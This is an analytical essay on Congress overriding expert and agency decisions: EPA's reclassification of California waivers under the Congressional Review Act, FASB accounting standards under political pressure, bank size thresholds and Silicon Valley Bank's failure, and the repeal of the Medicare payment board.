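Howell first had to decide whether EPA had done anything that a court could review. EPA's lawyers argued that it had only sent a report. But EPA had stated in each of the four waivers that the waiver was not a rule, and the forms it later sent to Congress described each one as a final rule. Howell reasoned that either EPA had reclassified the waivers or its administrator had misled Congress, and she accepted the first explanation.

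The Congressional Review Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission under this chapter". She then read the last three words as limiting this bar to duties that the Act itself creates, such as reporting a rule or passing copies to committees. Whether a decision is a rule or an order depends on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, from which the Congressional Review Act takes its definition of a rule. California could therefore challenge the relabelling but not the report. Otherwise an agency could avoid judicial review of almost any decision by calling it a rule and sending it to Congress.

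This looks like the part of the ruling most open to attack on appeal. The Congressional Review Act borrows the general definition but adds exemptions, and EPA had announced that the waivers were rules "under the CRA". A decision about how the Act applies can fairly be called a determination under it. EPA also relied on *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read "determination" broadly and refused to review the government's ending of temporary protection for Syrians and Haitians. Howell replied that the immigration law in that case has wider wording, because it barred review of any determination "with respect to" its subject. Commentators on Mondaq found it not entirely clear why the classification should fall under the general law.

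Her reasoning on whether the waivers are rules or orders is stronger, partly because EPA hardly contested it. The Administrative Procedure Act counts a licence as an order and defines a licence to include a "statutory exemption or other form of permission". EPA decided each waiver by applying the three statutory tests to one request from one state, without using rulemaking procedure. In 2009 it explained that a waiver directly determines only California's rights, and that any effect on carmakers or other states comes from other laws. EPA's point about national effects has some force, since the car standards reach about 40 percent of the market, but a decision in one party's case can affect many others and still be an order. The point fails for the small-engine waiver because, as California noted, federal law forbids other states to adopt that standard.

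The fuel industry has argued both that waivers are rules and that they are not. Two trade associations, one for fuel makers and one for the oil industry, joined the case on EPA's side. Howell noted that both had relied in 2009 on EPA's position that the waiver was not a rule, but by 2021 the fuel makers' association was arguing that waivers were major rules.

To sue, California had to show an injury that a court could remedy. The risk that Congress would cancel the waivers did not qualify, because no judge can order Congress not to legislate. Howell accepted two other injuries. First, a licence holder has a right to written notice and a chance to correct problems before an agency starts to withdraw the licence, and California would lose that right if its waivers became rules. Second, the state was already spending money on replacement measures, because it relies on the waivers to meet federal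 air-quality limits and could lose federal highway money if it misses them.

The injunction in Howell's *Order* (2026) forbids EPA to give effect to the reclassification of the four waivers "and other such reclassifications". EPA had sent Congress two more waivers in July, and Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* counts those as covered. But the order binds only EPA. Congress already had the reports, members had introduced more than a dozen resolutions against the six waivers, and California conceded that the court could not tell Congress to ignore them.

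| Sent to Congress | Waivers | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Zero-emission cars, zero-emission trucks, heavy-engine nitrogen oxides | Cancelled in June 2025; the states' lawsuit continues |
| June 2026 | Car greenhouse gases (2009), car standards (2013), their restoration (2022), small engines | Resolutions introduced; injunction against EPA under appeal |
| July 2026 | Ships at berth, harbour craft | Both houses have voted to cancel; awaiting the president |

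The House voted 216 to 211 in September to cancel the waiver for ships at berth. The Senate followed on 3 December by 51 to 46, and it passed the resolution on tugboats, ferries and other harbour craft by 50 to 39, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules for Ships* (2026). Two Republican senators, Bill Cassidy and John Curtis, opposed the resolution on ships at berth, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026).

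The rule for ships requires many vessels to plug in to electric power on shore, or capture their exhaust, while they are docked. LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026) gives the state's estimate that smog-forming emissions from container, passenger and refrigerated-cargo ships have fallen by 80 percent since the state began phasing in the requirements in 2014. Republicans argued that the rule raises prices and that the equipment for capturing exhaust is not advanced enough. The objection about prices concerns a policy choice about who should pay for cleaner air. The objection about equipment is a technical claim, and manufacturers' lack of workable technology is one of the things EPA considers under the third ground for refusal. Congress could reject EPA's answer to that technical question without examining it.

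California asked Howell on 15 October to void EPA's actions permanently (Chiem 2026, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*). The administration has appealed, telling the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the injunction intrudes on Congress's authority (Goldberg 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). The fuel groups, on the same side, argued that the Act bars review (Setty 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*). Neither court had announced a decision by 5 December. A win for California would not by itself revive a waiver that Congress has cancelled by statute.

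### Land plans and the Boundary Waters

GAO took the opposite view on federal land plans, which helped those who wanted to cancel them. The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, writes a plan for each area it manages that sets where companies may drill or mine and where ranchers may graze cattle. In 1997 GAO found that a similar plan for a national forest in Alaska was a rule, and in 2017 it reached the same conclusion about one of the Bureau's own plans. Agencies mostly kept issuing plans without sending them to Congress, and Congress did not pursue the matter.

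When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) finds that a decision an agency never submitted to Congress is a rule, the Senate treats the rule as received on the day the GAO's opinion is published in the Congressional Record, which starts the 60-day review period. Congress first used this method in 2018 to cancel a five-year-old bulletin on car loans.

In June 2025 GAO found that land plans for North Dakota, the Miles City area of Montana and the Central Yukon region of Alaska were rules. By the end of the year Congress had cancelled all three, on votes that split almost entirely by party. It had also cancelled a plan for the Buffalo area of Wyoming and two decisions on oil leasing in Arctic Alaska. The Miles City and Buffalo plans had ended new coal leasing on federal land in the Powder River Basin, the country's most productive coal region. Lawsuits over the Wyoming coal plan were dismissed.

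GAO's reading is easier to defend for plans than EPA's is for waivers. A plan sets terms for everyone who will use an area over about the next twenty years, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a rule. But the Act works badly on such a document, because a resolution must cancel all of it or none. The North Dakota and Central Yukon plans dealt with wildlife, recreation and grazing as well as minerals. The North Dakota plan had replaced one from 1988. Federal law still requires the Bureau to plan for these areas, so it will eventually have to write new plans that are not "substantially the same" as the cancelled ones.

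The Boundary Waters decision was narrower. In January 2023 the Interior Department closed about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to new mineral leases and mining claims for 20 years. The land drains towards the Boundary Waters Canoe Area Wilderness, a protected region of lakes, and the Forest Service had studied how copper and nickel mining might affect the water. The House voted 214 to 208 in January 2026 to cancel the closure, and the resolution became law later that year. A mine would still need leases and permits, but the ban on similar rules would make it harder for a future administration to restore the closure.

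### Who gains from reopening old decisions

Zeldin justified sending the waivers to Congress by arguing that EPA must be accountable to it. If an agency could avoid the Congressional Review Act by not calling its decisions rules, the agencies with the most to hide from Congress would have the strongest reason to do so. The Justice Department made a related point in the California case. Critics often complain that Congress leaves hard choices to agencies, but here members had voted on the choice themselves.

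California replied in its 2026 complaint that all fifty states, through their senators, had accepted a fast procedure for canceling federal rules. No state had agreed to let Congress cancel state regulations the same way, and California doubted that any would have. Howell was more worried about the power this gives the agency, since an administration that can relabel an order as a rule to expose it to Congress can also relabel a rule as an order to protect it. She also pointed out that the Act expects an agency to report a rule before it takes effect, when nobody has yet planned around it, whereas California had based its air-quality plans on some of these waivers for more than a decade.

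The accountability argument would be more persuasive if the administration had sent Congress every old decision of the same kind. EPA has granted California at least 75 waivers and chose nine to send. No deadline applies to a decision that an agency never reported, so the agency's leaders can report it when Congress is most likely to cancel it. The supporters also accepted GAO's finding that land plans were rules but disregarded its finding that waivers were not.

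Under the Act, a rule cannot take effect until the agency reports it to Congress. If land plans are rules, as GAO concludes, then arguably any plan an agency did not report never took effect. Plaintiffs in an Oregon timber case make this argument, which would apply to every unsubmitted plan in the country. Many oil leases, grazing permits and timber sales depend on such plans, so those who rely on GAO's view may not want this result.

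Courts have mostly refused to hear such claims. Howell cites a 2009 decision in which the D.C. Circuit declined to strike down changes to a forest plan that the Forest Service had not reported, and a 2020 decision in which the Tenth Circuit treated an agency's failure to report a rule as an omission that judges may not review. Her narrower reading of the clause would not help the Oregon plaintiffs, because she too accepted that it covers a failure to report. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in Oregon, read the clause broadly in *Bernhardt*. If it keeps that reading, the Oregon argument will probably fail without any judge deciding whether a land plan is a rule.

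## Accounting standards and bank size thresholds

Members of Congress can also change an expert body's decision without passing a law. The private board that writes American accounting rules retreated under congressional pressure in 1994, after a nonbinding resolution, and again in 2009, after a hearing. For banks, Congress passed a law in 2018 that raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from the change, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets.

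### How a private board makes binding rules

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish accounts that follow "generally accepted accounting principles". The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes most of these principles. Its decisions do not change how much cash a company has, but they determine how much profit a company reports and how much capital a bank appears to have.

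In the 1930s Congress gave authority over company accounts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The SEC has left most of the drafting to private boards but kept the power to overrule them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, made this arrangement more formal. Section 108 lets the SEC recognise the standards of a private body that meets certain criteria, and the SEC (2003) did so for the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in a policy statement in the Federal Register. In it, the SEC told the board to use independent judgment so that its standards are free from bias and investors trust them. A company that ignores an FASB standard therefore risks breaking securities law, even though a private board wrote the standard.

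Until 2002 the FASB relied on publication sales and donations, many of them from the companies and accounting firms that had to follow its standards. Section 109 of the 2002 act replaced the donations with an annual levy on listed companies, based on their market value. The levy may not exceed the board's "recoverable budget expenses", and the SEC reviews it each year. According to the SEC's 2024 fee order, neither the FASB nor its parent foundation accepts contributions from the accounting profession.

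A company that dislikes a standard can no longer punish the board by withholding a donation, and the board does not need Congress to vote it money each year. Its funding is not fully separate from the federal budget, because the White House budget office has decided that automatic federal spending cuts under a 2011 law apply to the levy. The levy also protects only the board's income. Congress can still rewrite any standard by statute, end the SEC's reliance on the board, or threaten to do either.

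### Stock options

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company grants a million options at $10 when its shares trade at $10. A 1972 rule measured the cost as the gap between those two prices on the grant date, so the company recorded no expense. But an investor would pay perhaps $4 for each option, because the share price may rise and the holder doesn't have to buy if it falls. The FASB wanted companies to estimate that value and deduct it from their profits, which in this example would mean an expense of $4 million.

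The board received more than 500 letters before it published its proposal in June 1993, according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*. The six largest accounting firms jointly opposed the proposal. A memo for a rally in Silicon Valley warned employees that "7 Bureaucrats" were threatening their options. Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to stop the board, but it did not pass.

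In May 1994 the Senate instead voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the FASB to keep the old treatment of stock options (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). The text, Lieberman (1994), *Amendment No. 1668*, makes both technical and economic objections. The technical objection is that employees cannot sell their options, so any estimate of the value is unreliable and would make company accounts harder to compare. The economic one is that young companies would find it harder to raise capital and hire people. A 1993 memo on Lieberman's bill, preserved by the SEC Historical Society (1993), is franker in saying that the board's approach "may be defensible" as accounting theory but objecting to what it would do to jobs and competitiveness.

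The resolution had no legal force. But SEC chairman Arthur Levitt, who had supported the proposal, advised the board not to jeopardise its own future, and the board backed down. Its 1995 standard required companies to disclose the value of options in the notes to their accounts but not to deduct it from profit. Levitt later regretted his advice, fearing that he had invited more meddling. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told senators in 2002 that the intervention had let companies like his inflate their reported profits, according to a statement by two senators reported in CFO magazine.

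The FASB tried again in 2004, and the House tried to stop it. In June the House Financial Services Committee voted 45 to 13 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five top officers and delayed any standard until the government had studied the economic effects, as Reuters (2004) reported. The bill had support from both parties. Eshoo, whose district was in Silicon Valley, described herself in *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 3574, Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* as its lead Democratic sponsor. The full House passed it by 312 votes to 111. It died in the Senate, mainly because Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, opposed it, according to Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004). In December the board issued the standard that companies still follow.

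The FASB had its levy by then, but the levy probably deserves little credit, since the House threatened the board with a statute and not with a loss of income. The scandals of 2001 and 2002 had made it embarrassing to defend flattering accounts, and several companies had begun to deduct the cost of options voluntarily. The SEC also supported the board this time. The result might have been different with another chairman on the Senate committee.

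The 1994 resolution was partly right about the effects of expensing stock options. Companies granted far fewer options once they had to report the cost, and many switched to giving employees shares. In a 2012 study, Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu documented the drop but found little sign that executives took fewer risks as a result. The "grave economic consequences" predicted for new industries did not occur, and Silicon Valley's technology companies became some of the most valuable in the world. Congress is entitled to help start-ups hire people, but it could have done so through the tax code, where the cost would appear in the budget, without asking accountants to leave an expense out of the accounts that investors read.

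### Three weeks in 2009

During the financial crisis, banks held mortgage securities that hardly anyone would buy. Accounting standards required them to value many of these at fair value, the price in an orderly sale, but often the only recent sales were by desperate sellers. Bankers said this made them report losses they would never suffer. The rescue law of October 2008 restated the SEC's authority to suspend the standard and ordered the agency to study it. In December the SEC's staff advised against suspension. They did not think fair value had contributed meaningfully to that year's bank failures, but they recommended clearer guidance for frozen markets and reconsidering how companies record losses on securities they still hold.

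On 12 March 2009 Robert Herz, the FASB's chairman, appeared before a House subcommittee chaired by Paul Kanjorski of Pennsylvania. Members from both parties told him to change the rules quickly, and Kanjorski warned that Congress would act if the board did not. One bill would have transferred the SEC's authority over accounting to a new federal body. The FASB published proposals within days, allowed about two weeks for comments, and approved the changes on 2 April.

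One change let companies give less weight to prices from distressed sales and more to their own models. The other applied to debt securities that a company did not intend to sell. Only the part of a loss that came from borrowers failing to pay would now reduce profit, and the rest went straight to the balance sheet. Bank regulators at the time ignored the rest of the loss when they measured capital, so the change also made banks look stronger to their supervisors. Two of the five board members voted against the second change.

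The changes are easier to defend than the timetable. Both dealt with problems the SEC's staff had identified, and a calmer board might have made similar changes. Christian Laux and Christian Leuz, who reviewed the evidence in 2010, thought fair-value accounting was unlikely to have made the crisis much worse, which weakens the banks' case for urgency. Two weeks was too short for investors, who use the accounts, to answer banks that had been preparing their argument for months.

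The hearing also left opponents nothing to challenge. Section 1713 was a statute they could attack in court, and the ergonomics resolution put every member of Congress on record. In 2009 the full House never voted, and formally the board had decided for itself. The board's technical reasons for changing the standard are in the document, and Kanjorski's reasons are in the hearing transcript.

### The loan-loss delay of 2020

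The third episode did produce a statute. Under the old rules, a bank recorded a loss on a loan only when the loss had probably already happened, and critics blamed this for banks' delay in recording losses in 2008. In 2016 the FASB required banks to record the losses they expect over the life of a loan on the day they make it. A bank that lends $100 million and expects to lose 2 percent records a $2 million expense immediately. Large listed banks had to start on 1 January 2020.

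The pandemic began within weeks, and expected losses jumped. Bankers feared that recording them all at once would use up capital just when borrowers needed credit. The relief law of 27 March 2020 let banks postpone the new standard until the national emergency ended or until the end of the year, whichever came first, and in December Congress extended the option to the start of 2022. On the day the relief law was signed, bank regulators announced that banks could instead delay the standard's effect on regulatory capital while still showing investors the expected losses. This addressed the fear about lending while keeping more information available to investors. Most of the largest banks used the new standard even though they could have postponed it.

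The 2020 delay compares well with the 1994 resolution as an override. Congress had clearly acted, and the delay, like the saccharin moratorium, had an end date and left the expert standard in place. But it was one clause in a relief package of about $2 trillion, so members' votes are weak evidence of what they thought of loan-loss accounting.

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to set stricter standards for any bank group with $50 billion or more in assets. Many people came to think this threshold was too low, because compliance is expensive and a $60 billion bank that takes deposits and makes local loans is unlikely to endanger the whole financial system. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, agreed that the threshold should be higher, as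 did Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), who asked Congress in 2015 to raise it.

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of May 2018 raised the threshold to $250 billion. It passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31, with support from 17 members of the Democratic caucus. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, the act removed the automatic requirement for stricter standards but let the Fed impose them if it saw a need.

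In October 2019, when Randal Quarles was its vice chair for supervision, the Fed sorted large banks into four categories. SVB entered the lowest category, which had the lightest requirements, when its average assets passed $100 billion in 2021. The table compares those requirements with the older ones, using the Fed's analysis of what would have applied to SVB in March 2023.

| Requirement | Older rules | Rules in March 2023 | Who made the change |
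|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests run by the bank | Annual, with another mid-year | None | Congress |
| Stress tests run by the Fed | Every year from 2020 | Every two years, the first in 2024 | Congress ended the annual duty; the Fed chose the interval and the long phase-in |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 100 percent | None | The Fed |
| Bank's internal liquidity test | Monthly | Quarterly | The Fed |
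| Unrealised losses on securities held for possible sale | Deducted from capital | Bank could leave them out | The Fed, with other bank regulators |
| Plan for winding up the parent company | About every two years | None | Congress changed the default; the Fed did not restore the plan |

The liquidity coverage ratio matters most for what followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* attributes its removal for banks like SVB to the 2019 rule, not to Congress. That rule exempted banks in the lowest category unless they relied heavily on short-term wholesale funding. The 2018 act did require the Fed to vary its standards with a bank's size and risk, which the older law had only allowed, so the Fed was following the direction Congress had set, but it went further than Congress required.

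### The liquidity shortfall

SVB served technology start-ups, and 94 percent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and tried to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed it.

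The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later, with a cover letter from Michael Barr, who had succeeded Quarles. Barr wrote that SVB had failed through "a textbook case of mismanagement" and that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. He also blamed the lighter rules. Fed staff calculated what SVB's liquidity coverage ratio would have been without them. The ratio divides the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds by the net cash it would lose in 30 days of stress, and must be at least 100 percent. SVB's ratio would have been 73 percent in September 2022, its lowest month, about 91 percent in December 2022 (roughly $8 billion short), and 83 percent at the end of February 2023 (about $14 billion short).

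The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, had reached the opposite result in March 2023, estimating from public data that SVB would have passed the full ratio comfortably. Greg Feldberg of Yale, also using public data, thought it would have failed. The estimates could differ because the ratio depends on details that banks do not publish. The rule assumes that a company is much less likely to withdraw the money in its everyday operating account than its spare cash, and it limits how far mortgage bonds, which made up most of SVB's portfolio, count towards the total. The Fed used SVB's confidential monthly reports, so its figure is better.

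However, the Fed's calculation depends on an older criterion that has little to do with size. The full ratio applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and SVB met only the foreign exposure threshold, which it had crossed in 2020. The Fed acknowledges that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the requirement. Based on size alone, the older rules would have held SVB to a reduced ratio, which it would have met at about 102 percent.

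### Would stricter rules have saved the bank?

The Fed's figures imply that the full liquidity coverage ratio would have required SVB to hold roughly $80–90 billion in liquid assets. Withdrawals on 9 and 10 March would have come to more than $140 billion, over four fifths of the bank's deposits. An extra $14 billion in liquid assets would have covered about a tenth of that. The ratio assumes that between a quarter and two fifths of most uninsured business deposits leave in a month, and SVB's customers withdrew their money far faster.

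The capital rules would not have revealed the problem either. If SVB had deducted its unrealised losses on securities classed as available for sale, its main capital ratio would have fallen from 12.1 to 10.4 percent at the end of 2022, well above the 7 percent it needed. Most of the losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds classed as held to maturity. Accounting standards let a company carry such bonds at cost and report the loss in a note, much as they let companies report the cost of stock options in a note before 2004. Neither the older nor the newer capital rules counted those losses. In 2010 the FASB proposed carrying most financial instruments, including loans, at fair value, but it dropped the plan after bankers objected.

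The Fed's stress tests would probably have missed the danger too, because their 2022 scenarios assumed a recession with falling interest rates. In a study of the 2023 bank stress, the economists Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru found that about a tenth of US banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB, but only about 1 percent relied more on uninsured deposits. Their results suggest that the older rules, which looked mainly at liquid assets and capital, did not target SVB's unusual reliance on those deposits. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* goes further and blames inflation and the Fed's own rate rises instead of the 2018 reform.

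The better argument for the older rules is that they would have started a dispute about SVB's liquidity earlier. SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter, and investors and supervisors would have seen it fall short in 2022, when the bank still had time to raise capital or sell bonds calmly. The Fed's reviewers claim no more than this. In a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), they conclude that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient. Even that is open to some doubt, because SVB also failed its own internal liquidity test and supervisors did not force it to fix the problem in time. But SVB designed that test and could change its assumptions, which it could not have done with a ratio fixed by regulation.

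In 2026 Michelle Bowman, who voted for the 2019 rule and now holds Barr's post at the Fed, hired an outside firm, Starling, to review SVB's failure again. The stated reason, in the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, was that the first review had been internal, hurried and narrow. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling had close ties to Quarles. Bowman released preliminary findings on 18 September but not the full report. Supervisors knew, or should have known, of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and the review attributes their delay to a culture of risk aversion and unclear authority. It found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles caused the delay, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). The preliminary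 findings are mostly an assessment of three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell's (2026) *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

This finding concerns whether lighter rules made supervisors slow, not whether they left the bank with less cash. The Fed's 2023 calculation about cash therefore still stands, though supporters of the 2018 law will read the finding as clearing the law. If anything, Starling's account of the delay strengthens the case for a fixed number. It describes staff who thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain of being right, and a bank at 73 percent of a legal minimum would have given them that certainty.

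### Numbers in statutes and numbers in rules

A number in a statute is hard to change, so it goes out of date. If Congress had tied the $50 billion bank size threshold it set in 2010 to the size of the US economy, the threshold would have reached about $69 billion by 2018. Instead, Congress left it unchanged for eight years and then raised it to $250 billion, a decision to supervise fewer banks that had little to do with growth. Laws that identify powerful AI models by the computing power used to train them go out of date in a similar way, but faster.

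The Fed can change a number in its own rules more easily, through ordinary rulemaking, so it can make small corrections in either direction. Under the discretion Congress left it in 2018, the Fed could have restored the liquidity ratio for banks like SVB at any time without a vote. In July 2023 Barr proposed to make every bank above $100 billion count its unrealised losses on securities held for possible sale, but the Fed did not finish that version. The direction of changes has depended on who led supervision, and each change of president has brought a new leader with different views.

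Bowman now wants to raise the Fed's thresholds. Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026) reports that the Fed is considering raising its top threshold from $700 billion to about $1 trillion and starting some requirements at about $150 billion instead of $100 billion. The Fed cannot change the stress tests that the statute requires for banks above $100 billion, or the stricter standards for those above $250 billion. U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist are closest to the top threshold and would have the most room to grow. Two bank lobbies, one of them the Bank Policy Institute, asked in June for automatic indexing of the thresholds, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026).

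In October Bowman announced that the Fed would consider adjusting its fixed-dollar thresholds for inflation and growth every five years. She argues, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), that a fixed number stops reflecting the judgment behind it. This is true, and indexing would prevent another fivefold jump, but it would also let a bank grow with the economy for decades without anyone asking again whether banks of its relative size are dangerous. According to Reuters, indexing to nominal GDP, which counts both inflation and growth, could by itself raise the top threshold to about $960 billion and the lower one to roughly $150 billion.

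SVB had $209 billion in assets when it failed and would have been above a $150 billion threshold, but Signature Bank, which regulators closed two days later, had about $110 billion and would have been below it. Democrats in Congress say the 2018 law already weakened the rules and that asset thresholds, though crude, are a simple way to decide how strict the rules should be. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Fed was still developing the proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

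## The Medicare payment board designed to resist Congress

In 2010 Congress tried to shield an expert body from later statutes, a stronger protection than the FASB gets from its levy. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to slow spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. The board's proposals would take effect automatically, and the law restricted how later Congresses could respond. It also allowed Congress to abolish the board only during a few months in 2017. Congress abolished it anyway in February 2018, through an ordinary budget law, before the board had any members.

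### Why Congress wanted a board

Medicare spending per patient grew by 6.3 percent a year from 1985 to 2008, faster than medical prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board*. Any cut in what Medicare pays lowers the income of doctors, hospitals or insurers, who then lobby Congress to reverse it. An expert commission already advised Congress on payments, but Congress could ignore its advice. A 1997 law created a formula that automatically cut doctors' fees if spending exceeded a target, but Congress postponed the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014 and abolished the formula in 2015.

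Supporters of the board hoped that appointed experts with long terms could make cuts that members of Congress could not. The president would appoint 15 full-time members to six-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Medicare's trust funds would provide the board's budget, initially $15 million a year.

Congress also limited what the board could do. It could not propose to ration care, raise premiums or taxes, increase patients' share of costs, or change who qualified for Medicare. Until 2020, it also could not propose cuts to payments for hospitals and some other providers, because the same law already reduced them. That left mainly doctors' fees, drug plans and the private insurers that run Medicare plans. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the board to save $15.5 billion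 from 2015 to 2019, about 0.4 percent of Medicare spending.

### From a forecast to a cut

The process began each April, when Medicare's chief actuary would forecast average growth in spending per patient over a five-year period and compare it with a target. Until 2017 the target was the midpoint between general and medical inflation, and from 2018 it was economic growth per person plus one percentage point. If the forecast exceeded the target, the board had to save a percentage of Medicare spending equal to the excess, up to a cap. The cap rose from 0.5 percent for 2015 to 1.5 percent for 2018 and later years.

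Suppose that in April 2014 the actuary had forecast spending growth of 4.2 percent a year for the five years ending in 2016, with general inflation at 2.4 percent and medical inflation at 3.8 percent. The target would have been 3.1 percent, and forecast growth would have exceeded it by 1.1 points. That is more than the 2016 cap of 1 percent, so the cap would have applied. If Medicare expected to spend $650 billion in 2015, the board would have had to find $6.5 billion in savings.

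By 15 January 2015 the board would have sent Congress a plan. It might have taken $3.5 billion from private Medicare plans, $2 billion from drug plans and $1 billion from specialists' fees. If specialists had persuaded Congress to spare them, it would have had to find the $1 billion elsewhere in Medicare. Any member could have objected to a bill that saved only $5.5 billion, and waiving the savings requirement in the Senate would have taken three fifths of senators, normally 60. If no bill had become law by 15 August, the health secretary would have had to carry out the board's plan, and the lower payments would have started in January 2016.

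The 60-vote condition added little because the filibuster already sets a similar hurdle. The default did more to protect the board, since the cuts would have taken effect if a divided Congress failed to act. The law also barred senators from filibustering a plan that met the savings target, so a simple majority could move the cuts from one group to another but could not shrink them.

If the board failed to produce a plan, the secretary had to write one, so senators could not stop the process by refusing to confirm members. The law also barred courts from reviewing how the secretary carried out a plan.

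The actuary's forecast was an expert determination in the strict sense, and Congress had made the main policy choice by setting the target. But deciding whether to take a billion dollars from specialists or from drug plans is largely a choice about who should lose. Critics thought elected officials should make such choices in a programme that accounted for about 13 percent of federal spending. They also worried that a board told to save money would give too little weight to the quality of care.

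### One chance to abolish it

The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* preserves the board's statute, including the procedure for ending it. A member of Congress had to introduce a joint resolution, whose title and text the statute prescribed word for word, by 1 February 2017. Three fifths of each house had to pass it, and it had to become law by 15 August 2017. At any other time, a bill to repeal the board's protections was out of order, and again it took three fifths of the Senate to waive the objection there.

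Cohen and Cannon (2012) argued in *The Independent Payment Advisory Board*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, that if Congress missed the 2017 window, it could never again alter one of the board's proposals. The statute's wording gives them some support. It lists two conditions that would bar the secretary from carrying out a plan, a substitute law and the 2017 resolution, and joins them with "and", so both would seem necessary from 2020. The Congressional Research Service treated either one as enough. Cohen, who was lead counsel in a lawsuit against the board, and Cannon also wrote that the board could impose taxes and ration care, but the statute prohibited both. Critics at Cohen's institute later made the fairer complaint that the statute did not define rationing and that nobody could ask a court to enforce the ban.

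But the statute also undermined its own protection by describing the restrictions on Congress as rules of the House and the Senate, and by recognising each house's constitutional right to change its rules "at any time". The House used that right in January 2013, 2015 and 2017, when it adopted rules for the new Congress declaring that the board's special procedures did not apply (Hahn, Davis and Liu, 2017, *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*).

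### Eight years without a member

The chief actuary had calculated that Medicare's growth had been below the target in only four of the previous 25 years, so the board seemed likely to have to act often. But growth slowed, and the actuary did not find that it exceeded the target in 2013 or any later year. In 2016 he expected growth to exceed the target the next year by about 0.2 percent, according to a defence of the board published by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. But spending per patient grew by 1.1 percent in 2016, less than the 1.8 percent he had projected, and the forecast for 2018 fell from 4.3 percent to 1.5 percent. In July 2017 he reported that growth would probably first exceed the target in 2021. President Obama never nominated anyone to the board.

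The lawsuit failed for the same reason. Eric Novack, an orthopaedic surgeon in Arizona, argued that Congress had given the board legislative power without an intelligible principle to guide it. The district court rejected the argument, but the Ninth Circuit set that ruling aside in *Coons v. Lew* (2014) and ordered the claim dismissed as premature, because Novack's losses depended on a forecast nobody had made and cuts nobody had proposed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2015, so no appeals court decided whether the board was constitutional.

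In 2017, members of both parties introduced the resolution that the law allowed. The House version had 207 cosponsors, 25 of them Democrats, according to ProPublica's *H.J.RES.51* (2017), but it stalled that February. In July, Grealy told a House subcommittee on behalf of the health industry that the resolution could end the threat "once and for all" (*Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*, 2017). Nearly 800 organisations had asked Congress for repeal. The August deadline passed without a vote.

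Missing it did not prevent repeal. In early November the House took up an ordinary repeal bill under a resolution that waived all points of order against considering it (Congressional Record, *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 849*). The bill passed by 307 votes to 111, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders. That week Lopez Bauman and Sandefur (2017), two staff members of the Goldwater Institute, the conservative group behind the lawsuit, still called the board's power "irrevocable" in *One cheer for this week's effort to repeal the IPAB*. Three months later Congress put the repeal into a budget deal, which the Senate passed by 71 votes to 28. The Social Security Administration's *Independent Medicare Advisory Board* dates the repeal to 9 February 2018.

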